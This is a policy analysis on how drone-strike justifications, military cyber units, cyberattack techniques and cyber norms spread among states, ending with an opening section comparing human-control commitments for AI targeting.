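On August 21, 2015, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Raqqa. Parliament had refused to support strikes in Syria in 2013, and a year later had approved them only in Iraq. Prime Minister David Cameron told MPs that Khan had been planning attacks on Britain and that there was no government in the area to work with. He called the strike a "new departure" and said it was not part of the coalition's campaign in Syria. The week of his statement, Britain's UN mission told the Security Council that the strike was also in collective defense of Iraq.

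This looks like the pattern that critics predict. In January 2014 the barrister Jemima Stratford advised a parliamentary group that the American view of anticipatory self-defense was unlawful and that Britain had not adopted it. Three years later the British government publicly endorsed a very similar view.

But in 2004 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had already told the House of Lords that the meaning of an imminent attack "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats". Although the American reading had been public since 2011, Britain made no such strike until the Islamic State was recruiting Britons and plotting attacks in Britain. The government set out its full criteria only in 2017, more than a year after Khan's death. The threat explains the timing of the strike better than the precedent does, though the precedent probably helped ministers defend it afterwards.

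China had a similar opportunity to use an armed drone but did not take it. In 2013, Liu Yuejin, a senior official in the Ministry of Public Security, told a state-run newspaper that Chinese police had considered sending an unmanned aircraft with 20 kilograms of TNT to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord they accused of murdering 13 Chinese sailors in 2011. China instead put Naw Kham on trial and executed him.

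Relying on another analyst's account, Schmidt and Trenta write that legal worries seem not to have decided the matter. Chinese leaders apparently wanted a public trial to show off their police and courts. On that account, China preferred an arrest even though ten years of American strikes had given it a precedent. The evidence can't support a much stronger conclusion, because it is one official's version in a state-run newspaper. That official, Liu, may even have told the story to warn criminals across the border that China could reach them.

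### How partial secrecy made strikes normal

The strikes also had to become acceptable inside the United States. President Gerald Ford banned assassination by executive order in 1976, after a Senate inquiry into CIA plots against foreign leaders. Until September 2001, presidents treated the ban as a strict limit on killing named individuals. Banka and Quinn (2018) argue in *Killing Norms Softly* that a practice officials had treated as forbidden became routine through what they call quasi-secrecy.

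They describe four stages. The government first changes its policy in secret. Journalists then report the new practice, and officials refuse to confirm or deny it. Next, officials leak favorable details while the program remains classified. Finally, if opposition stays weak, the government admits to the practice and releases selected facts and legal arguments.

This left opponents without an agreed set of facts or an official who had to answer their criticism. Meanwhile, news coverage got the public used to drone strikes. When the Obama administration published casualty figures in 2016, they drew little reaction, perhaps because many people assumed that Congress and the courts had settled the matter years before. Banka and Quinn do not claim that either Bush or Obama planned all this, or that it would work every time. They note that the public did not accept every controversial practice of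 those years so easily, and suggest torture as a comparison.

They concern American opinion, and other countries were harder to persuade. *Not completely the new normal*, a study of Human Rights Watch's campaign against targeted killing, argues that no international norm permitting the practice had yet emerged. The campaigners failed to stop the strikes, but the United States agreed to some of the limits they wanted.

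The partial secrecy of the American strikes probably also slowed the spread of the legal precedent. Foreign governments could see from the news that the strikes worked, but for years they had no detailed American legal claim to cite. They could copy the secrecy instead. Israel gave no legal justification for its reported attacks on Hezbollah in Syria between 2013 and 2016, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not acknowledge the strikes they reportedly carried out in Libya in 2014. A count of public statements would miss any government that learned this secrecy from the United States.

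### The effect on conduct

American arguments changed how some allies defended their strikes, but there is little sign that they changed which states carried out strikes. The Netherlands comes closest to showing such an effect. In September 2014 its government did not think it had a sufficient legal basis to attack the Islamic State in Syria, but by June 2015 it did. The foreign minister said the position had changed because it was now clear that the group was continuously attacking Iraq from Syria. The American letter of 2014 may have made the new position easier to take, but the Dutch government did not give that as its reason.

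Legal arguments can matter a lot in countries like the Netherlands, where ministers have to satisfy their own lawyers and parliament. When Germany's government asked the Bundestag to approve sending forces, it also argued that Syria was unable or unwilling to stop the attacks. If the American reading of the law led to more strikes, it most likely did so among democracies that already had close ties to the United States.

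The link is weaker elsewhere. Schmidt and Trenta, following another scholar, list Turkey's 2008 offensive in Iraq and Colombia's raid into Ecuador the same year as cases where governments used American practice to justify their actions, but Chachko and Deeks found no clear official legal justification from either government. By late 2023, more countries had used large armed drones for strikes at home than abroad, and a government that bombs its own territory doesn't need to argue that a neighboring country is unwilling to deal with a threat. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it cited Article 51 itself, which has been in the UN Charter since 1945.

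The United States has stretched its own argument. In September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. President Trump told Congress that the strike was self-defense, made necessary by the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with the threat. Just Security reported that a law professor who had argued for the unwilling-or-unable test was among the scholars who raised concerns about this and other recent claims of self-defense.

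## Cyber operations: the spread of military units and attack techniques

Governments have kept their cyber operations even quieter than the United States kept its drone strikes, so they have seldom had to defend them in public. Their cyber units and attack techniques are easier to trace than their justifications. Dozens of militaries have founded cyber units since 2000, and at least one country seems to have copied an attack it had suffered. By most accounts, two democracies, the United States and Israel, carried out the best-known cyberattack, Stuxnet.

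### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. Researchers discovered it in June 2010, after it had escaped the plant and spread around the world. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility, but participants in the operation told The New York Times in 2012 that the two countries had released it together. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* quotes the Times report.

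Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, described the attack in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. One version of the operation closed the centrifuges' valves, and another changed how fast they spun. The machines seemed to break at random, so many of the Iranian scientists blamed ordinary faults, and some lost their jobs. The attackers had built a replica of the Natanz equipment, using centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and tested their code on it repeatedly.

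President Obama, who inherited the program from George W. Bush, saw it as an option between more diplomacy and bombing. But according to the Times, he also worried that if the United States acknowledged using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use this to justify their own attacks, so he kept quiet about it. Critics now have a similar fear about military AI.

Stuxnet showed every government that code could break machines, but it also alerted defenders to the threat. As Smeets pointed out, the next time centrifuges fail in Iran, the engineers will immediately suspect a cyberattack. Iran set up a Cyber Defense Command in November 2010, five months after Stuxnet was discovered. The timing fits a response to Stuxnet, but five months is a short time to plan a new command, so the preparations may have started earlier.

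### From Wiper to Shamoon

In April 2012, a program called Wiper erased data on computers in Iran's oil industry. Four months later, another program, Shamoon, destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company. The US National Security Agency attributed the Aramco attack to Iran.

NSA analysts connected the two events in a top-secret April 2013 document that Edward Snowden later gave to The Intercept. They wrote that the Aramco attack was the first of its kind they had observed from Iran. They added that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry and had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". They prepared the document for a meeting with their British counterparts, not to persuade the public.

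The same document covers another set of Iranian attacks, which began in August 2012 and flooded American banks' websites with traffic. For these attacks, the analysts cited intercepted communications as evidence that Iran was retaliating for Western action against its nuclear program. According to the longer extract that Meister published in *Wie man in den Wald ruft*, Iran considered the attacks a success and was adapting its methods to get around the banks' defenses. Stuxnet may therefore have given Iran a reason to attack American targets, but it did not supply the method, because hackers had been flooding websites for years and the technique has little in common with sabotaging a centrifuge.

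The Aramco attack looks much more like copying. Iran hit the same industry in the same way, only four months after Wiper. But the analysts seem to have inferred from this resemblance that Iran had learned from Wiper. They cited no intercepted communications on this point, though they had for the banks, and did not compare the two programs' code. Viruses that erase disks have existed for decades, so Iran hardly needed Wiper to learn that they were possible. It may have learned instead that wiping an oil company's office computers causes a great deal of trouble for little money. Prussia's neighbors likewise already had railways, and learned a new use for them from the Prussian army.

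There is little sign that Iran felt it had been given permission. It has never acknowledged the Aramco attack, so it has never had to cite an American or Israeli precedent. The NSA analysts did not name whoever attacked Iran's oil industry. If the attacker was not a democracy, the clearest case of copying in this area has nothing to do with democratic conduct. If the attacker was a democracy, Iran still learned by being attacked, much as Russia learned from Ukraine's racing drones, and would presumably have learned as much from an autocracy.

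Stuxnet's methods spread more slowly than the cruder technique, which Iran needed only four months to use. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, describes how Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group, caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2016 by exploiting a known flaw in Siemens relays. He said in the interview that the group had become more skilled as it learned how Ukraine's power grid worked. So six years after Stuxnet became public, a capable military was still learning to sabotage physical equipment largely through its own practice.

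### How quickly militaries founded cyber units

*Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, by the political scientist Craig, counted five military cyber units across 95 countries in 2000 and 63 in 2017. The count includes units that only defend their own networks, because governments are more willing to announce a unit than to say what it does.

Craig (2020) found in his doctoral dissertation, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, that China, North Korea and the United States had the oldest military cyber units, all from the late 1990s. One democracy and two autocracies therefore started within about a year of each other, more than ten years before Stuxnet became publicly known.

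Countries began founding military cyber units at a faster rate in 2010. Craig's yearly totals imply that a country without a unit had about a 2 percent chance of founding one in any given year from 2001 to 2009, and about a 9 percent chance from 2010 to 2017. Craig suggests this was "perhaps" a response to Stuxnet. The United States also created its Cyber Command in 2010, which gave other militaries a model to copy. But the rate could have risen without any copying, because governments and industries were coming to depend more on the internet.

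Craig then asked whether countries founded units after being attacked. For each country in each year, he checked whether it had suffered a known cyber incident in the previous three years.

| Recorded attack in the previous three years | Country-years | New units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |
| No | 1,041 | 32 | 3.1% |

A country that had recently suffered an attack was about 3.2 times as likely to found a military cyber unit as one that had not (9.8 divided by 3.1). The difference is too large to be explained by chance.

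Attacks can account for only about a quarter of the 51 new cyber units in the table. If the attacked countries had founded units at the same rate as the others, they would have created about six (3.1 percent of 194). They created 19, an excess of about 13. Attacks were linked to a tripling of the rate, but they were uncommon, and countries with no recorded recent attack founded the other 32 units.

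Even the figure of 13 isn't an estimate of how many units the attacks caused. A country with a hostile neighbor is more likely to be attacked, and more likely to want a cyber unit even if no attack comes. Rich countries with many computers offer attackers more targets and can more easily pay for a unit. Both attacks and units also became more common over the period, so a comparison that ignores the date will partly reflect the difference between 2006 and 2016.

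The excess of 13 could also be too low. Victims often keep attacks secret or never notice them, and Craig's table would then list those countries as unattacked. A government that had never been attacked might also have founded a unit because it read about Stuxnet.

Another problem is that the denominators include years in which a country already had a unit and so could not found its first. Craig gives the period as twelve years, but 1,235 observations from 95 countries make thirteen years each, probably 2005 to 2017, so no years can have been left out. Going by his yearly totals, countries already had a unit in about three in ten of the observations. Countries with units also suffered more recorded attacks, so excluding those years would probably widen the gap between the two rates, though it would not make the comparison causal.

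More importantly for the argument about democracies, a country that founds a unit after an attack is responding to a threat, whoever the attacker was. The table would look the same if Russia and China had carried out every attack in it and no government had paid any attention to what the United States or Israel did.

### Rivals without imitation

Craig's dissertation used regressions to separate some of these influences. It covered 194 countries from 2000 to 2017 and tried four combinations of variables. The outcome was whether a country had a military cyber unit in a given year, not whether it founded one that year, so a unit founded in 2004 counts again in every later year.

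The number of international rivals a country had was a significant predictor of whether it had a military cyber unit in all four models. In one model, a country with an average number of rivals had a 12 percent chance of having a unit, and an increase of one standard deviation in rivals raised that chance to 28 percent. Technical skill, which Craig measured by results in international mathematics and programming competitions for school students, mattered about as much. The same increase in skill raised the chance from 12 to 33 percent. National wealth and the size of the software industry made no significant difference.

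Of the four models, past attacks were significant only in the two that left out the competition results. Part of the threefold difference in the simple table may therefore exist because countries with skilled programmers both attracted attacks and could staff a unit.

Whether a country's rivals had cyber units was not statistically significant in any of Craig's models. In the raw data, countries with a unit had at least one rival with a unit 43 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for countries without one. But a country with many rivals is more likely to have at least one with a unit, and the association disappeared once Craig accounted for the number of rivals. He concluded that cyber forces do not appear to follow the usual pattern of an arms race, in which each side builds because the other did. The estimates are imprecise, so a modest effect remains possible.

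Countries with enemies wanted cyber units but do not seem to have waited for their enemies to get them first, which fits poorly with a simple version of the fear argument. The regressions also gave no sign that democracies or rivals of the United States were more or less likely than other countries to have a unit.

Apart from rivalry, Craig's most consistent predictor was the number of years since the invention of the World Wide Web. This variable is a proxy for everything that changed worldwide over time, including cheaper technology, Stuxnet and the creation of US Cyber Command. These models, like the drone studies, could therefore fail to detect an American influence that reached every government.

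Craig also used skill, rivals and the other variables to identify the five countries most likely to create a unit next: Serbia, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Croatia and Ireland. The Czech military was planning a cyber headquarters, according to news reports in 2018, and Croatia announced a cyber command in 2019. The model was therefore modestly successful, even though its only measure of American influence was the passage of time.

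### Help from allies

Craig's models did not include allies, which turn out to matter. *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion* (Kostyuk and Sidorova, 2024) studied when 160 countries published their first national cybersecurity strategy, which sets out a government's goals for protecting its networks. Seventeen had one by the end of 2010, and 80 more followed in the next eight years.

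The results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.25 means that a country's chance of adopting a strategy in a given year is 25 percent higher than a similar country's, so a 5 percent chance would become 6.25 percent. Each ratio below is for an increase of one standard deviation, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| Influence | Hazard ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Past large cyberattacks on the country | 1.03 | 0.93–1.15 |
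| Membership of international organizations | 1.33 | 1.18–1.59 |
| Strategies already adopted by allies | 1.25 | 1.06–1.47 |

The interval for attacks includes 1, so attacks made no clear difference. The other two results hardly changed when Kostyuk and Sidorova tested all the explanations in one model. Sharing an official language with earlier adopters had no clear effect. Democracies were almost twice as likely as other states to adopt a strategy in a given year.

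The Organization of American States, for example, agreed on a regional cybersecurity strategy in 2004 and then sent experts to help member governments write their own. In 2014, it helped Jamaica's government draft its first strategy at a two-day event in Kingston. With this help, Jamaica could produce a strategy without having been impressed by an American cyber operation.

Strategies are only documents, and mostly defensive ones, but *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity* (Kostyuk, 2024) found a similar pattern in military cyber forces. Alliances explained the spread of these forces between 2000 and 2018 more consistently than threats did. Allies that already have cyber forces train partners that don't, because a weak partner's networks put the whole alliance at risk. The partners accept because this is easier than building a force alone, and some also invest so that their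 allies will not abandon them in other kinds of conflict.

Some of this effect may come from threats that allies share. South Korea, for example, founded its cyber command in 2010. Either its close alliance with the United States or the threat from North Korea, which had set up a cyber unit in the 1990s, would be enough to explain the decision.

If Kostyuk is right, democracies sped up the spread of cyber forces, mainly by deliberately teaching friendly countries. Holding back would have slowed some of those countries, but it is hard to see how it would have slowed China or North Korea, which started as early as the United States did. Autocracies can also be models for other countries. Russia published the first national strategy, in 2000, and several of its neighbors adopted its broad idea of "information security", which treats unwelcome information as a threat alongside hacking.

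### Founding a unit and making it work

*The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) divides adoption into five stages, whereas all the studies above treat it as a single step. The stages are pre-adoption, introduction, modification, expansion and full implementation. Blessing built a dataset of cyber forces and used multistate survival models to estimate separately what moves a military from each stage to the next. An ordinary survival model would record only when a country first had a unit.

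Blessing argues that a military's size affects how it changes. The American military moved in small steps. It set up a joint task force in the late 1990s, created Cyber Command in 2010, and decided in 2017 to make it a full combatant command. He contrasts this with Estonia's much smaller military. On this account, outside pressure can lead two countries to introduce cyber forces at about the same time, but each country's own organizations determine how its force develops. Foreign influence on the first step may therefore be a poor predictor of how capable the force is ten years later.

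Smeets's work centers on the gap between setting up a military cyber unit and conducting operations. By May 2022, more than 40 states had publicly established a military cyber command, and at least a dozen more planned to. Craig's figure for 2017 is higher, at 63, probably because it includes small defensive units that are not commands. Smeets told the podcast Hear This Idea that he was puzzled by how few of the countries with commands were conducting operations.

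Smeets writes that a military cyber command needs linguists, lawyers, strategists and specialists who choose targets, as well as people who find software flaws and write and test tools. For Stuxnet, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped to collect intelligence on the centrifuges. Attackers must also map a target's network and practice on a realistic copy of it, which can cost more than the attack code. Secret software flaws get the most attention, but attackers often don't need them, because makers of industrial control systems take an average of 150 days to fix a known flaw and their customers may take much longer to install the fix.

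Legal limits can also keep a cyber command from operating. In Germany and the Netherlands, according to Smeets, the command needs a mandate from parliament before it can attack and may not operate in peacetime, even to spy. As a result, it struggles to recruit good people and keep them in practice. AI has become much better at writing code since Smeets published his list, which should reduce the need for some technical staff, but it doesn't remove the need for a mandate.

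Few states actually carry out cyber operations. Nakayama (2023), in a review of Smeets's *No shortcuts*, names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples, and all but the United States are autocracies. If the American example had worked mainly by making cyberattacks seem acceptable, the countries that care most about American approval should be prominent among the attackers. Instead, many of them founded cyber commands and then did little with them, at least in public.

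Another review of the book, American University's *Book Review*, reports that the effort needed to organize cyber operations has widened the gap between strong and weak militaries. This surprises people who think of hacking as a cheap weapon for the weak. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025) similarly argue that money and technology may not be enough, and that a military's professionalism can decide whether it develops a cyber force at all. Horowitz's theory would predict this for an innovation that is easy to announce but requires a military to reorganize.

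Countries have kept founding military cyber units. Lithuania's began work on January 1, 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Defence Command (Lithuania)*. Defence24, a Polish defense news site, reports that many of NATO's 32 members have dedicated cyber units while others are still forming them, and that Spain plans to expand its command to 1,200 people by 2030. Britain announced a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command in 2025, but Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) explains that it does not carry out attacks, so counting it as another adoption would be misleading. Attacks remain the job of the National Cyber Force, which the military and the intelligence agency GCHQ have run together since 2020.

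US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, its director told lawmakers (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). The article does not divide the missions into attack and defense. The Pentagon is still working out how to staff the command. In August 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced what he called the command's largest transformation in more than 16 years, including a new system for managing talent (*Pete Hegseth Unveils Cybercom 2.0*, 2026). Some members of Congress would rather create a separate cyber service, which would take at least a year and $10 billion, according to a think-tank study described in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026).

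## Cyber operations: what became of the agreed rules

Governments were still able to agree on rules for cyber operations after Stuxnet. In June 2015, five years after its discovery, experts from 20 countries recommended that states not damage one another's critical infrastructure. The group included experts from the United States and Israel, which by most accounts built Stuxnet, and from Russia and China. In this case, early users helped write the later limits, whereas critics of democratic military AI fear that early use rules such limits out. However, the limits have had only a limited effect on what states do.

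### The norms of 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains 11 voluntary norms. Under the best known, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public, if that activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". Under other norms, states should not harm another country's cyber emergency teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

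The infrastructure norm was an American proposal. Just Security reported in 2015 that the United States wanted states to observe it in peacetime, and that Secretary of State John Kerry, in Seoul, had called for a line between responsible and irresponsible behavior. Regardless of what it had done in Iran, the United States had an obvious interest in such a rule because so much of its economy ran on computers.

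The wording leaves governments a lot of discretion. The experts wrote that norms do not prohibit action otherwise consistent with international law, so a government that considers an attack lawful self-defense can carry it out and still claim to respect the norm. States also classify critical infrastructure differently, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* pointed out.

On December 23, 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, every UN member later reaffirmed the norms in a working group open to all. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at about a third of states, and all 193 UN members support the infrastructure norm. But governments could endorse it without signing a treaty, accepting inspections or giving up a weapon. The infrastructure norm depends on international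 law, and governments have been slower to commit themselves in detail on how that law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on it.

Later talks added little. A new expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, and the working group finished in July 2025 with a report that "broke little new ground", according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026). A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. At its first substantive meeting, in July 2026, delegates again listed critical infrastructure among their main worries, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

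### Attacks on infrastructure since 2015

On the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers broke into three regional power companies in Ukraine, opened circuit breakers by remote control and cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The United States later charged officers of Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that also caused the blackout of December 2016. A Russian expert had joined the consensus on the infrastructure norm six months before the first attack.

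NotPetya followed in June 2017. Hackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it scrambled the files of any company that installed it. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. The program disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, ministries and energy companies, then spread abroad to firms such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military, which denied involvement.

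Russia could argue that neither case tests the norm properly. The United States had proposed the norm for peacetime, and Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014, though it also denied that. The norm also covers only intentional damage, and the attackers may not have meant to hit Maersk.

An attack on Poland is harder to excuse, because Russia and Poland are not at war. On December 29 and 30, 2025, hackers attacked about 30 renewable energy sites and a large heat and power plant. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* blames Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and states that the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers also stopped a steam turbine at a second plant, which serves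 50,000 people, but that no customer lost power. Muncaster links the campaign to Sandworm, a Russian military group, so the two accounts name different agencies but both point to Russia.

Britain and the European Union responded with their first joint cyber sanctions on July 13, 2026, a week before the Global Mechanism met. Russia did not defend the attack. Its mission to the EU replied that Russia was ready to help investigate cyber incidents, but that the EU preferred to make public accusations, according to *Постпредство России заявило об уклонении ЕС от расследования кибератак* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

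Governments have accused Iran as well. In July 2022 a cyberattack disrupted public services in Albania, which blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. The *Declaration by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* (EEAS) condemned the attack as contrary to norms "repeatedly endorsed by all UN Member States". More recently, France blamed Iran for an attack on refrigeration at 700 supermarkets, according to a small news site (YAC News, *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences*, 2026). The norm protects supermarkets under some lists of critical infrastructure but not others.

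A state can also prepare an attack without breaching the norm, which covers damage and disruption but not access. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid.

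Democracies have not clearly kept to the norm either. Iran has blamed Israel for cyberattacks that shut down fuel pumps across Iran in 2021 and 2023. Israel has never acknowledged responsibility. After American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have" for the power outage in Caracas. He did not say whether he meant hacking. If he meant hacking, he was boasting about the kind of attack that the norm, which the United States proposed, was supposed to prevent.

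Most accused governments deny such attacks rather than claim a right to carry them out. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, these denials could mean they recognize the norm. But denial also protects an attacker from retaliation, so states would probably deny attacks even if the norm did not exist.

Hackers have still rarely caused blackouts, but that is not good evidence of restraint either, because such blackouts are difficult to cause and missiles work better in a war. On December 2, 2026, hackers defaced the website that Kyiv residents use to follow power cuts (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Russian strikes on the energy system had caused the cuts.

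### The US–China agreement on commercial theft

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone who did. The promises did not cover ordinary spying. This suited the United States, which had long said that it spied for national security but did not steal secrets for American companies. The Group of 20 large economies adopted a similar pledge that November.

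This promise is easier to test than the UN norm because a security company was counting intrusions before and after it. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. The company identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them at American organizations. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

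Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But FireEye found that the fall in espionage had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

| Event | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Xi sets out his campaign against corruption | January 2013 | More than a year before the fall |
| The security firm Mandiant exposes a Chinese military hacking unit | February 2013 | More than a year before the fall |
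| The United States charges five Chinese officers | May 2014 | About when the fall began |
| News reports describe planned US sanctions | August–September 2015 | More than a year into the fall |
| Obama and Xi reach their agreement | September 2015 | More than a year into the fall |
| China moves its military cyber units into a new force | December 2015 | About 18 months into the fall |

The criminal charges fit the timing best. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, emphasized them in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, though he had a stake in the success of his own cases. Xi's reforms fit almost as well. He took charge of a new national body for internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include soldiers who hacked companies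 for private profit. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline in attacks but may have kept it going. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, said the various pressures had "all contributed" (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*).

The fall may also be smaller than it looks. FireEye mainly saw its own customers' networks, and one skeptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. The company's monthly figures appear to count every break-in that was still active, so an intrusion that lasted six months would be counted six times. The figures could drop if companies removed hackers sooner, even if just as many were getting in. Victims often take months to notice an intruder, so the count for May 2016, published that June, was probably too low. Late discovery may make the fall look larger than it was, but it cannot explain a fall that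 started two years earlier.

FireEye could not establish whether China had broken the agreement. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One prepared to take data about navigation software from an American technology company. Such data could help an army or a commercial competitor, and only spying for the competitor would have broken the agreement.

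In 2019 Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, called the quiet period a "short hiatus" and found that Chinese cyber espionage had risen again after Trump's election, as relations with Washington deteriorated. It also suggested that part of the earlier fall reflected more sophisticated Chinese operations, which would be harder to detect. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from dozens of technology companies and accused China of breaking its 2015 promise.

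### Defend forward and similar doctrines

In September 2018 the Pentagon announced that it would "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile cyber activity "at its source". Cyber Command would enter the foreign networks that attackers used, watch them and sometimes disable them, instead of waiting to block attacks on American networks. On the day of the midterm elections that November, it reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had posted political messages under fake American identities.

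An operation like that does not damage critical infrastructure, so it can be consistent with the UN norm. But it makes entering another country's networks in peacetime routine. Clingendael warned that the United States could lose its allies' trust if it operated through their networks, and that the approach could cause escalation between countries that communicate badly.

Several democracies announced more aggressive cyber policies around this time or later, but most had other reasons. A Canadian law that took effect in 2019 allows "active cyber operations" abroad, but the government introduced it in June 2017, more than a year before the Pentagon's announcement. France published a doctrine for offensive operations in January 2019. Its defense minister, Florence Parly, described a recent intrusion into her ministry's email that resembled the work of Turla, a group the EU now says Russia's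 FSB controls (EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*). South Korea's 2024 strategy called for "offensive" cyber defense and focused on North Korea.

Japan came closest to naming another country as its model. Its national security strategy of December 2022 introduced "active cyber defense" and set the goal of matching or surpassing "leading Western countries" in cybersecurity. A law passed in May 2025 lets the police and the military enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. These powers closely resemble the American doctrine of defending forward, and the United States had been urging Japan to improve its security. The case also fits Kostyuk's finding that cyber forces spread through alliances. But the Japanese strategy did not single out the American doctrine, and Japan had itself suffered serious attacks.

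The doctrine cannot have started the wider spread of offensive programs. According to Clingendael, American intelligence chiefs told the Senate in 2017 that 30 countries were already developing offensive capabilities. China has mainly used the doctrine to accuse the United States. In a 2024 report denying the American claims about Volt Typhoon, China's national computer virus center cited "defend forward" as proof of American aggression, not as permission for China to do the same.

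### When promises changed conduct

Chinese intrusions began to fall before the two presidents made their agreement, so its text could not have caused the initial decline. By September 2015, China was under pressure from American prosecutors, who had named its officers, and from Washington's threat of sanctions just before Xi's state visit. Xi also wanted more control over the military's hackers, which gave him his own reason to stop some of them.

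Russia had less to lose over Poland. Britain and the EU formally blamed it more than six months after the attack. Britain had already sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine, so sanctioning another 24 was unlikely to influence Moscow much. The UN norm also set no agreed penalty for other governments to impose. They could cite it when they condemned an attack, as the EU did over Albania, but the attacker had usually already taken condemnation into account.

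America's own spying did not prevent China from reducing its hacking. Edward Snowden leaked documents about American spying in 2013, and FireEye thought the leaks had weakened Washington's position. They gave Beijing a reply to American complaints, and a 2014 editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the United States of "hypocrisy and arrogance". Chinese intrusions began to fall at about the same time.

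However, the United States said it did not itself do what it was asking China to stop. It would find that claim harder to make about attacks on infrastructure, because a government accused of sabotaging a power plant could cite Stuxnet or Caracas. The United States would then have to explain why its own operations were different.

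## Human control of AI targeting: the commitments, the practice and what the record predicts

Like the cyber norms of 2015, most promises about human control of AI in war are voluntary, and governments can interpret them in several ways. None of the main ones sets a minimum time for a person to examine a target before approving an attack or gives outsiders a way to check compliance.

### What the commitments require

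The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required since 2012 that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats wrote that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that this judgment is different from manual control of a weapon. On this view, a commander who learns that only enemy tanks are in a valley, and fires a missile that searches the valley for tanks, has exercised judgment even though nobody chose which tank to hit. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews when the military urgently needs a weapon.

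A British campaign group, Article 36, introduced a rival phrase, "meaningful human control", in 2013. Supporters of the phrase generally want the people using a weapon to know what it will do, understand the place where they are using it and be able to step in. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses the phrase too. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of November's talks in Geneva, urged governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

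The two phrases can lead to different judgments about the same attack. Suppose a commander approves overnight strikes on any rocket launcher inside a ten-kilometer box, then goes to sleep. The directive could allow this if the commander had good reason to expect only launchers there. Someone applying the ICRC's standard would accept launchers as targets, but would also ask whether the box was too large, whether a whole night was too long, and who could stop an attack if a family drove into the area.

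| Text | What it requires of people | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
| "Meaningful human control" (2013) | Understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, and a chance to step in | The ICRC, campaigners and many states that want a treaty |
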